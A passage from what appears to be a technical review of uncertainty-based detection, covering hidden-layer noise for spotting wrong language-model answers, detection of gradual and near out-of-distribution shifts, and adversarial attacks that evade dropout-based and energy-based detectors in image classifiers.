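The same noise vector was used in all 13 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so independent vectors would partly cancel. If the noise simply accumulated, each entry of the total would have a standard deviation of 0.07 with independent vectors and 0.26 with one repeated vector.

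The model answered each of the 1,319 grade-school arithmetic questions in the GSM8K test set ten times. The detector compares only the final numbers, so two correct solutions with different working still count as agreement. Its score is the answer entropy

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of answers that end in the number j.

| Final numbers in ten answers | Answer entropy |
|---|---|
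| 18 ten times | 0 |
| 18 nine times, 16 once | 0.325 |
| 18 five times, 16 five times | 0.693 |
| 18 seven times, 16 twice, 20 once | 0.802 |
| Ten different numbers | 2.303 |

The fourth row, for example, is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.802. The table uses natural logarithms. The paper's example uses base 10, which divides every value by 2.3 but doesn't change the ranking.

AUROC here is the probability that a question the model gets wrong has a higher entropy than one it gets right. It rose from 0.7156 with next-token sampling alone to 0.7614 when hidden noise was added. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the noise did not improve detection by making the model worse at arithmetic. Litian Liu and colleagues also report improvements with other datasets, models and measures of uncertainty.

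The two kinds of disagreement, measured separately, had a correlation of 0.58. Each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, which suggests that they carry different information. But an entropy estimated from ten answers has a large random error, so even two runs of the same method would not correlate perfectly. The correlation between repeated runs would show how much of the difference comes from this error.

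### Does the noise sample plausible models?

Litian Liu and colleagues interpret the noise as a way to include model uncertainty "in the Bayesian sense". If a layer computes Wh + b, adding ε to its output has the same effect as changing the bias from b to b + ε. Each noisy answer therefore comes from a model with slightly different weights.

A Bayesian method would also need those weights to be plausible given the training data, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. The researchers chose the size of the noise on validation questions, separately for each model and dataset, whereas a posterior distribution over weights doesn't depend on the questions someone asks later. The noise is also one-sided, with an average of 0.035 in every entry, so the sampled models are centred on a shifted version of the trained model. All ten answers share this shift, so the shift alone doesn't make them disagree.

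Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, address this objection in practice. If the improvement persists across models, datasets and uncertainty measures, the noise is useful whether or not it approximates a posterior. That result would support the detector without proving the Bayesian interpretation.

A theoretical defence comes from Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. For small changes in the weights, the variance of a predicted probability is approximately

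gᵀ C g

where g is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights and C is the covariance of the weights. Estimating C requires the training data, which are usually unavailable for language models. If every weight instead has the same variance σ² and varies independently, the expression becomes σ²‖g‖². One backward pass gives ‖g‖², so no sampling is needed.

Treating all weights alike can be better than estimating C from the wrong data. Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned a text classifier on messages from 20 newsgroups, then estimated C from messages about a single subject area. The resulting uncertainty rankings had correlations of 0.920 to 0.962 with the ranking based on the full data. Equal variances gave 0.979. (This supports equal noise on all weights, whereas Litian Liu's method varies only one shared vector in the upper layers.)

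The variance σ² of the hidden-layer noise doesn't affect the ranking of inputs if ‖g‖² is the only score, but it does if the score also includes uncertainty from the output probabilities. Answer entropy combines uncertainty from the hidden noise and the output probabilities, and σ² determines how much each contributes. It is therefore worth tuning σ², but the resulting entropy shouldn't be treated as a purely epistemic measure.

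Grünefeld and colleagues then tested how well sensitivity to weight changes predicts wrong answers from four language models. They used factual questions from TriviaQA and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to weights, ‖g‖² | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output uncertainty, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
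| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Semantic entropy is like answer entropy, but it groups answers by meaning. On TriviaQA, weight sensitivity was close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Grünefeld and colleagues explain that a model can be equally confident in right and wrong facts, and that plausible weights may agree even when the answer is wrong. Their test shows that this kind of uncertainty can be almost useless for predicting whether an answer is correct. It doesn't directly refute the arithmetic result, because it uses a gradient instead of actual noise and covers different questions.

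### Newer models and other kinds of noise

In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) added noise to the attention weights of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They kept each answer fixed and compared the next-token probabilities under two draws of the noise. At every token, the average entropy of the two predictions gives the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and their disagreement gives the epistemic part. They summed each part over the answer.

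This table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. MATH500 contains much harder problems than GSM8K. DeepConf is a confidence score based on the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy, no noise | 0.740 | 0.580 |
| DeepConf, no noise | 0.833 | 0.719 |
| TokUR, aleatoric part | 0.810 | 0.824 |
| TokUR, epistemic part | 0.783 | 0.829 |

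TokUR did much better than the other scores on MATH500, but disagreement between noisy models is probably not the main reason, because the aleatoric part excludes that disagreement and did almost as well. This part resembles the average token entropy in the first row, but TokUR sums the entropies instead of averaging them. Long answers therefore get higher scores, and answers to hard problems may be longer and more often wrong.

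The epistemic part of the uncertainty failed on one test of factual writing. Zhang and colleagues ranked texts from Qwen-2.5-3B by uncertainty and kept the more certain half. Ranking by the epistemic part gave a factual precision of 45.3%, which is worse than expected from choosing at random, since the precision for all texts was 52.4%. Ranking by the aleatoric part gave 61.5%. In a separate test on mathematics, AUROC tended to fall as the questions got harder.

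Noise can also enter at the first layer. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds it to the vectors that represent the input tokens and measures the variance of each generated token's probability. Function words such as "at" tend to have low variance. Tokens that carry information from earlier reasoning steps can have high variance, so high variance may indicate an important step rather than a mistake.

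A noise level that suits one model can be useless for another. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added Gaussian noise to every layer of eight models as they processed a sentence. They looked for levels strong enough for a model to detect but weak enough that it could still answer easy questions. The standard deviations ranged from 0.001 to 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and from 0.14 to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B.

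All eight models could also identify which of two sentences had been perturbed, with about 80% accuracy or more when the perturbation was strong enough. Some of the variation between noisy answers might therefore be a reaction to the noise itself rather than a sign that the question is difficult.

### Replacing the noise with a distance

Litian Liu's team has since proposed detectors that need only one answer and no noise. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted a score from image classification that measures how far a hidden vector is from the point where the model would prefer another token. For the two likeliest tokens, with output weights w_1 and w_2, this distance is

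D = (difference between the logits) / ‖w_1 − w_2‖

Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the last hidden layer. The two most likely tokens then swap places with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and D is the distance from the hidden state to the boundary where the two tokens are equally likely. When D = σ, this probability is 16%. Sampling with noise in the last layer is therefore a slow way to estimate D, which we can calculate directly. Noise in earlier layers can provide more information, because its effect also depends on how much the later layers amplify it.

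The full score divides D by the length of the hidden vector (for models whose output layer has no bias), then averages over several alternative tokens and over the whole answer. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, it had an AUROC of 0.764, against 0.743 for the best of three methods that compare several sampled answers. On commonsense questions, it had 0.692, against 0.642. Scoring raised the time per token only from 31.9 to 32.7 milliseconds, while noise injection requires generating ten complete answers.

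The main comparison does not include noise injection, and the two papers use different criteria to label answers as wrong, so their AUROC values aren't comparable. The single-answer method can lose its advantage on TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

### Wrong answers and unfamiliar questions

These detectors are all designed to predict whether an answer is wrong, which is a different task from recognising an unfamiliar input. A model can make a mistake on a familiar kind of arithmetic problem and can answer a new kind of question correctly.

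Suppose a detector identifies wrong answers perfectly, scoring them 1 and correct answers 0. If the model gets 20% of familiar questions and 30% of unfamiliar ones wrong, the detector's AUROC for recognising unfamiliar questions is

0.5 + (0.30 − 0.20)/2 = 0.55

A perfect error detector is thus barely better than chance at telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5 if the model has the same error rate on both, and below 0.5 if the unfamiliar questions are easier.

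Some wrong answers also produce no disagreement between samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all sampled answers to a question agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. According to *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly, so missing knowledge is not the only cause. *HACK* (2025) found more of these confident errors at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Adding noise to the hidden layers can expose some of them, but not those where the model keeps giving the same answer under noise.

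Rewording a question is another way to look for fragile answers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model answers wrongly in every equivalent wording from those it answers correctly in at least one. For the second group, the model can produce the right answer without new information, so a wrong answer to one wording is weak evidence that its training data lacked the subject.

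Researchers disagree about how closely epistemic uncertainty, errors and unfamiliar inputs are related. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty as strongly correlated with both OOD inputs and questions that tend to cause hallucinations. Grünefeld and colleagues reject the assumption that it measures distance from the training data. They point out that a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, even when the input is far from every training example. Their near-chance result on TriviaQA also weakens the case that epistemic uncertainty is linked to errors.

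Litian Liu and colleagues did not test noise injection on shifted data. The nearest evidence concerns trained hallucination detectors, which *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes as working well within one domain but generalising poorly to others. Noise injection needs no training, but a noise level tuned on arithmetic may also be wrong for medical questions.

Testing for shift would require labelling inputs by their source instead of answers as right or wrong. *AP-OOD*, by Hofmann and colleagues, gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that receives a cooking recipe. If the model summarises the recipe well, an error detector should accept the summary, but an OOD detector should still flag the recipe.

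## Small and gradual shifts

Inputs can move away from the training data gradually, as when a camera lens gets dirty, or abruptly, as when someone sends a recipe to a news summariser. Ideally, a detector's score would rise steadily as a gradual shift grows, starting before the network makes many mistakes. A detector that works well on plainly different data may not do either.

### Rotated digits and random synapses

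Dutta, Detorakis and colleagues (2022), in *Neural sampling machine with stochastic synapse allows brain-like learning and inference*, turned handwritten digits a few degrees at a time. Their network, a neural sampling machine, has its noise in the connections between units, which they call synapses. Unit i adds up

u_i = Σ_j (ξ_ij + a_i) w_ij z_j + b_i

and takes the sign of the total as its state. Here z_j is the state of unit j, which is +1 or −1, w_ij is the weight of the connection, and a_i and b_i are constants for the unit. The random number ξ_ij is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with a new draw in every run.

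This noise is multiplicative, as in dropout, but it acts on single connections. Between hidden layers, z_j² is always 1, so the noise in u_i has variance p(1 − p) Σ_j w_ij² whatever the input. The length of the hidden vector, which strongly affects the spread under dropout, therefore has no effect here. The input does change how close the average total is to zero. Suppose 300 units feed into one unit through weights of size 1, with p = 0.5 and both constants at 0. The noise then has a standard deviation of 8.7. If 180 units push the total up and 120 push it down, the average total is 30 and the unit takes the state +1 in 99.97% of runs. If the split is 155 to 145, the average total is 5 and the unit takes the state +1 in 72% of runs.

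Dutta and colleagues built and measured the two parts of such a connection: a transistor that stores the weight, and a switch that turns on at a slightly different voltage each time. They then used the measurements to simulate a network with three hidden layers, which classified 98.25% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

The rotation test used images of the digits 1 and 2, each turned in steps of 6 degrees, with 100 runs per image. The network classified the first seven images of the 1 correctly, up to 36 degrees if the series starts upright, with an output entropy of 0. At larger angles it misclassified the 1 as a 2 or a 4, its outputs ranged from 0 to 1 between runs, and the entropy was large. The results for the 2 were similar. An ordinary network without noise had an entropy of 0 throughout.

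On these two digits, the entropy was a good warning of mistakes, but it didn't rise steadily with the angle. A 1 turned by 30 degrees had entropy as low as an upright one. Dutta and colleagues don't report accuracy or entropy by angle for the whole test set, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

We would expect a flat start if the output changes only when the noise moves the network across a decision boundary. The table uses the formula from the discussion of language models, Φ(−D/σ), where D is the distance to the boundary and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

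| Distance to the boundary | Chance of a different answer in one run | Chance of at least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 13% |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 90% |
| 1σ | 16% | almost 100% |

A shift that moves an input a quarter of the way to the boundary, from 4σ away to 3σ away, would usually leave all 100 answers the same.

### Images corrupted by degrees

The best-known early study of graded shift is a larger one, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). It also used rotated digits, along with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. It measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. A network that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time has a gap of 0.20. This table shows how the error varied over the 80 corrupted versions of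 CIFAR-10.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Dropout throughout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Dropout throughout the network kept confidence close to accuracy for at least half of the corruptions, but not for the most damaging ones. Dropout only before the last layer was no better than no dropout. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased for every method they tested.

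A poorly calibrated network can still be used to detect a shift. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% while confidence falls from 95% to 85%, the network is badly overconfident, but its lower confidence is still a sign of the shift. In a test on newsgroup messages, most methods had the highest output entropy on text from an unrelated collection, lower entropy on messages from unseen newsgroups, and the lowest on messages from familiar newsgroups, as they should. When the networks were trained on digits, however, most methods had very low entropy even on letters.

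*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) tests how well seven methods distinguish CIFAR-10 images from corrupted versions, averaging results over 19 types of corruption. It reports the area under the precision–recall curve, for which chance is 50 if there are equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. An ordinary classifier's top probability scored 56.4 at the lowest corruption strength and 75.0 at the highest, while the paper's own method scored 58.8 and 79.7. Both scores rose with each increase in strength, but they started close to chance. Both methods were scored using aleatoric uncertainty rather than the spread across samples.

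*GEM-FI* (2026) suggests that uncertainty does not rise for a mildly corrupted image because the image still contains enough evidence of its class for a confident prediction.

Detection depends on the type of change as well as its size. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorted test images by how far their content and their appearance differed from the training data. Most detectors performed much better as the difference in content grew, although a few relied less on content. Some also flagged images with familiar content but a very different appearance.

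Sampling gave a weak signal in object detection. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) compared dropout with stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks of a residual network at random. They trained three object detectors on ordinary photographs and tested them on increasingly unusual pictures, from scenes in bad weather to tattoos. As the pictures became more unusual, accuracy dropped sharply, while output entropy rose consistently but only slightly. Dropout and stochastic depth gave nearly identical results.

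Part of the reason may be that, for two of the detectors, the entropy was averaged over all the object classes, so doubt about one or two classes hardly changed the average. The detectors also discard objects below a confidence threshold before uncertainty is measured, so an object that the network no longer recognises at all adds nothing to the entropy.

Rising curves like these can also make detection look easier than it is. Dutta and colleagues compared a rotated digit with an upright copy of itself, and studies of corruption usually compare the same test images before and after corruption. A detector in use has no clean copy to compare. It has to distinguish a slightly blurred photograph of one scene from a sharp photograph of another, and the network's uncertainty may differ between the two scenes by far more than the blur adds.

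### How many samples a small change needs

Sampling adds an error of its own. If we estimate a variance from n independent Gaussian samples, the estimate has a relative standard error of

√(2/(n − 1))

With 50 samples, the typical error in the estimated variance is 20%, so a shift that raises the true variance by 10% is smaller than the error. The table gives the AUROC of a detector that ranks inputs by estimated variance, assuming that all familiar inputs share one true variance and all OOD inputs share a higher one.

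| Samples per input | Relative error | AUROC, variance 10% higher | AUROC, variance doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 14% | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 6% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Fifty samples are more than enough to detect a large shift but nearly useless for detecting a small one. Ovadia and colleagues found little benefit from more than about five dropout samples, but they measured the quality of the averaged prediction. An average can be good enough for classification with far fewer samples than it takes to estimate the variance precisely enough to rank inputs.

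Real inputs also differ in their true variance, which makes small shifts much harder to detect. If the logarithm of the variance has a standard deviation of 0.5 among familiar inputs, about a third of them have a variance more than 1.65 times the typical value or less than 0.61 times it. A 10% rise in variance then gives an AUROC of 0.53 with five samples and 0.55 with either 50 or an unlimited number. More samples reduce only the error in estimating each input's variance, and after the first few dozen, the variation between inputs is the larger problem.

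Langevin samples are less informative than the same number of independent ones because each state starts from the previous one. In the example with one hidden unit, every step kept 90% of the distance from rest. The deviations of two states k steps apart therefore have a correlation of 0.9^k, and their squares, which determine the variance, have a correlation of 0.81^k. Adding up these correlations gives the effective number of samples for estimating the variance:

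n_eff = n (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81) ≈ 0.105 n

A chain of 1,000 steps gives about as much information as 105 independent samples, so the AUROC for detecting a 10% rise in variance is about 0.69, compared with 0.93 for 1,000 independent samples. Matching 1,000 independent samples would take about 9,500 steps after burn-in. Halving the step size reduces the variance from 0.211 to 0.205, closer to its exact value, but also halves the effective number of samples. Successive states are most strongly correlated in flat valleys, where the spread is widest, so a spread detector's estimates are least reliable for the inputs it is most important to flag.

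Physical noise can have the same problem. Dutta and colleagues model each switch's voltage threshold as an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is Langevin dynamics in a quadratic energy. If the thresholds change little between runs, successive runs use many of the same connections.

None of this helps if the shift leaves the true spread unchanged, as in the one-unit example and in Perski's network with additive noise. The AUROC would then be 0.5 even with a million independent samples.

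### Judging a batch

A shift that is too small to see in one input may be obvious in several hundred. With the natural differences assumed above, a 10% rise in the variance increases its logarithm by 0.095, which is 0.19 of the logarithm's standard deviation between inputs. Averaging over m inputs divides that standard deviation by √m. If we know the normal average and accept false alarms in 5% of batches, a batch of about 240 inputs is enough to detect the rise 90% of the time, even though a single input gives an AUROC of only 0.55.

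This assumes that the variance of each input is known exactly. If it is estimated from 50 samples per input, the batch needs about 275 inputs, or 13,750 runs in total. With five samples per input, it needs about 845 inputs but only about 4,200 runs. Running many inputs a few times each takes fewer runs here than running a few inputs many times, because each new input helps average out natural differences between inputs as well as sampling error.

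*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), the early study of batch detection, used statistical tests to check whether a batch of new inputs and a batch of familiar ones could come from the same distribution. It varied the strength of the shift and the share of inputs affected. The approach that worked best overall tested the outputs of an already trained classifier rather than the raw pixels. The same tests could compare energies, sample spreads or settling times. A test on the whole distribution can also detect changes that leave the average unchanged, such as a shift that widens the spread for half the inputs and narrows it for the other half.

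Some later studies report averages over groups of inputs, which is closer to batch detection than to judging one input. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) describes a test on 271 brain scans with artificial corruptions. Disagreement among three separately trained networks rose by about 31% with blur and 23% with an intensity bias, several times the rise in a single network's uncertainty. If disagreement varied between scans as much as the variance in the example above, a 31% rise would give an AUROC of about 0.65 for one scan, while the average over 271 scans would almost certainly reveal the shift. Disagreement also became slightly worse at locating errors within a scan, with AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86. These samples come from separate networks, so the result doesn't show that adding noise to hidden layers would produce as strong a response.

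Pooling has fairly severe limits. A batch test can show that the data have changed but not which inputs are responsible, so it is better suited to monitoring a hospital scanner than to deciding when a car should brake. It can also miss a shift that affects few inputs. If only a tenth of the batch has changed, the average moves a tenth as far, and detecting the shift takes about a hundred times as many inputs. A batch can also be unusual when every input in it is normal. For example, a thousand ordinary images of the digit 4 would fail a comparison with MNIST.

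### Recent results on near-OOD data

Small differences between datasets remain hard for sampling detectors to detect from a single input. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a new kind of noise on networks that mark roads in aerial photographs, blood vessels in retinal images, and structures in microscope images of brain tissue. For each task, the OOD images came from another collection of the same kind. The score was the variance of the outputs, averaged over all pixels. The table gives AUROC.

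| Method | Roads | Retinas | Brain tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.531 | 0.822 | 0.873 |
| Successive outputs | 0.570 | 0.832 | 0.885 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.573 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| Random activation functions | 0.567 | 0.905 | 0.954 |

All four methods compare several outputs for the same image, and all were close to chance on roads. "Successive outputs" is the method of Durasov and colleagues. It had reached 0.671 in their own road test, which used the Massachusetts photographs as the OOD data instead of the training data. Random activation functions did better than dropout on every test and reached 0.951 on the easier task of distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers.

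In each run, this method randomly picks one of two activation functions for every unit. If both are equally likely, the variance this adds to a unit is a quarter of the squared difference between the two functions. The classifiers switched between their usual activation function and SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. ReLU and SiLU differ by at most 0.28, when a unit's input is about 1.3 or −1.3, and by almost nothing for large inputs. The strongest activations therefore get the least noise, whereas dropout gives them the most. The road and medical networks used tanh as the alternative. Because tanh levels off at 1, its difference from ReLU grows with the activation. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues used only five runs per image, so sampling error may account for some of the method's weakness on roads, although averaging over many pixels reduces that error.

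In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) sampled weights rather than hidden states and used far more samples. They trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew 500 sets of weights. This table gives AUROC, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
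| Entropy, one ordinary network | 0.827 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.834 | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.969 |
| Mutual information | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.608 | 0.564 |
| Largest average logit | 0.848 | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.976 |

On the near-OOD set, sampling improved detection with entropy by less than 0.01. Mutual information did worse on scenes and textures than on the near-OOD set, which Raina and Schmah attribute to the simple distribution they assumed for the weights. It did much better on digits. The CIFAR-10 result shows that disagreement between samples doesn't have to increase as images become less like the training data.

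In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested energy scores and several softmax-type scores, but no sampling detector. He trained a network to recognise four apple-leaf diseases and healthy leaves. He used flowers as near-OOD data, and cars and textures as far-OOD data. He also trained the fine-tuned network on 1,600 outlier images, using the energy margins of Liu and colleagues.

| Score, AUROC | Flowers | Cars | Textures |
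|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.415 | 0.482 | 0.775 |
| Energy, no further training | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.777 |
| Energy, fine-tuned with outliers | 0.952 | 0.938 | 0.942 |

Plain energy was worse than chance on flowers and barely better on cars. Shah describes it as a meaningful improvement over softmax confidence, but on flowers it was slightly worse. (He also gives the softmax AUROC on flowers as 0.58 elsewhere in the paper. That is almost exactly 1 − 0.415, so one of the two figures probably has the ranking reversed. Both are poor.)

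The hidden layer contained more information than these scores used. Scoring each image by the distance from its hidden vector to the five nearest training vectors gave an AUROC of 0.81 on flowers, using a single run of the same ordinary network.

Shah expected cars to be easy to detect, but for most of his methods they were about as hard to detect as flowers. "Near" and "far" usually describe how images look to people, but a network trained only to tell leaf diseases apart may have no features that separate a car from a leaf. In their 2025 comparison, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoided this problem in part by measuring distance with a separate network.

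### Thresholds set on far-OOD data

A developer who tests a detector only on far-OOD data may choose a threshold that fails on near-OOD data. Suppose familiar inputs have scores drawn from N(0, 1), near-OOD inputs from N(1, 1), and far-OOD inputs from N(5, 1). The AUROC is then 0.76 for near-OOD inputs and 0.9998 for far-OOD inputs.

| Threshold | Familiar inputs rejected | Far-OOD inputs caught | Near-OOD inputs caught |
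|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 99.96% | 26% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 6.7% |
| 3.4 | 0.03% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

The middle threshold misses 93% of the near-OOD inputs, even though it looks best on the far-OOD data, where it makes few mistakes of either kind. Setting the threshold from familiar data alone, for example to accept 95% of familiar inputs, avoids tuning it to far-OOD data, but the detector still misses most near-OOD inputs.

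Testing on far-OOD data can also lead to the wrong choice of detector or noise level. If several settings all score above 0.99, the test can't show which of them would respond to a small change. Spread may even increase under one shift and decrease under another, since dropout clouds can be tighter for OOD inputs than for familiar ones. A threshold that flags wide clouds might then work on one far-OOD set but reject mostly familiar inputs under another kind of shift. Testing at several strengths of the expected shift, with separate clean and shifted images, would reveal both problems before the detector is used.

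## Adversarial inputs

Good results on ordinary OOD data are a poor guide to how a detector performs under attack. Dirty lenses and unfamiliar subjects produce shifts that have nothing to do with how the detector works, while an attacker studies the detector and chooses the shift it handles worst. The digit network of Hein and colleagues, for example, separated noise images from digits almost perfectly until the researchers altered the noise.

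### Aims, knowledge and limits

An attacker may want an OOD input to look familiar, so that a system acts on it instead of rejecting it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls this an overconfidence attack. An underconfidence attack makes familiar inputs look OOD. In a hospital, such an attack could force a doctor to recheck scans that the system had read correctly. An attacker may also try to change the classifier's prediction while keeping uncertainty low, so that a wrong answer passes the detector. A defence against one of these attacks may not work against the others.

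The result also depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, consider attackers who don't know that a detector exists, attackers who know its design but not its weights, and attackers who know both. If the detector uses random noise, even a fully informed attacker normally doesn't know the numbers drawn in a particular run, only their distribution.

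Finally, a test needs a limit on how far each input may change. This limit usually applies to each pixel value separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 it is often 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Carlini and Wagner instead look for the smallest change that succeeds and report its Euclidean length.

### How small changes add up

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose the gradient of a detector's score with respect to these numbers has an average absolute size of 0.05. If every number moves by 8/255 in the direction that helps the attacker, the score changes by about

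3,072 × (8/255) × 0.05 ≈ 4.8

Each number contributes only 0.0016, but all the contributions have the same sign. In the example from Liu and colleagues, the energies of a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number differed by 4.08, so a change of 4.8 would reverse their order. (The gradient of 0.05 is an illustration, not a measurement from their network.)

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If each of the 3,072 input numbers moves up or down by 8/255 at random, and every gradient entry has size 0.05, the standard deviation of the score's change is 0.087. An attacker who chooses each direction so that all the changes push the score the same way moves it √3,072, or about 55, times as far. A detector can therefore be stable under random noise and still fail under attack.

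This first-order estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant throughout the change. In a real network the gradient varies, so attacks that take many small steps are usually more effective than those that take one large step.

The same reasoning applies to the energy of a classifier's outputs. At T = 1 its gradient is

∇E(x) = −Σ_k p_k ∇f_k(x)

where p_k are the softmax probabilities and f_k the logits. When one class dominates, this is almost exactly the gradient of the largest logit with the sign reversed. Raising the largest of ten logits by 4.8 lowers the energy by at least 4.8 − log 10, or 2.5, whatever happens to the other nine. An attack can also raise the top probability by lowering the other logits, and energy might detect some attacks of that kind. But an attacker who knows that the detector uses energy can target it directly.

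### Why randomness is not enough

Noise makes a detector's score vary from run to run, which might seem to leave an attacker without a fixed target. But let s(x, ξ) be the score of input x under the noise ξ. The average score

S(x) = average of s(x, ξ) over ξ

depends only on x. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, make this point about classifiers that sample: the average prediction is deterministic even though every run is random. Sample spread is no different, since a variance is the average of a square minus the square of an average. A detector that averages many runs gets close to S(x), and so can an attacker who draws new noise from the same distribution.

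Noise makes the gradient harder to estimate. Suppose the true gradient entries have size 0.05 and a single run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each. An attacker who relied on one run would get the direction right for about 60% of the pixel values and move the score by about 0.95, instead of the 4.8 possible with the true gradient. Averaging over 10 runs would move the score by 2.7, and averaging over 100 runs would move it by almost the full 4.8. The noise makes the attack require more computation but does not remove the weakness.

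A detector that uses only a few runs is less predictable, which can help an attacker. If the detector draws new noise at each attempt and catches an altered input 90% of the time, an attacker who submits that input ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Unpredictability also makes defences harder to evaluate. Hill and colleagues found many images whose predicted label varied when they averaged about 10 samples but was consistently correct with about 150. A test with too few samples would count some of these images as successful attacks.

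### Dropout as a detector of attacks

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues used dropout to detect images altered to change a classifier's prediction. They expected these images to lie away from the training data, where networks with different dropout masks would disagree. Their detector combined the variance over 50 runs with a density fitted to the last hidden layer. Its AUROC for separating altered images from normal and randomly noisy ones was 0.926 on MNIST digits, 0.902 on house numbers and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

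The variance alone did not reliably detect every attack. An attack that stopped as soon as the prediction changed raised the variance of 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images, but one that continued well beyond that point raised it for only 4.0%. The likely reason is the distance from the decision boundary. When an image is just past the boundary, noise often pushes the prediction back, so the runs give different predictions. When it is far past the boundary, every run gives the same wrong prediction. The density fell for 98.8% of images from the longer attack, so the combined detector still reached 0.954 on it.

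None of these attacks took the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated ten detectors, including the dropout detector, and defeated all of them. The dropout detector caught 75% of altered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack ignored it. It still caught 60% of the images from their first attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector. A second attack with a better objective succeeded 98% of the time. Someone who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust, when in fact the attack was badly designed.

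Dropout did force attacks to change images more. On MNIST, the average length of the change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to visible. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, but people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken. Keeping the weights secret added little protection, since MNIST images designed to fool one network also fooled a separately trained one 90% of the time.

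The density in the last hidden layer did worse on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the altered images had a higher density than the originals. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower density for most altered images, using a different network and a different version of the attack.

Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to improve on uniform dropout. For each image, their detector chooses the probability of keeping each hidden unit to minimize output uncertainty. They expected this to reduce uncertainty more for normal images than for altered ones, widening the gap between the two. On a mixture of seven attack settings on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.717 with uniform dropout to 0.760, but against one multi-step attack it fell from 0.696 to 0.670. Their test against an attacker who knew about the detector used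 only a single-step attack, which is weak evidence of robustness.

### Attacks on OOD detectors

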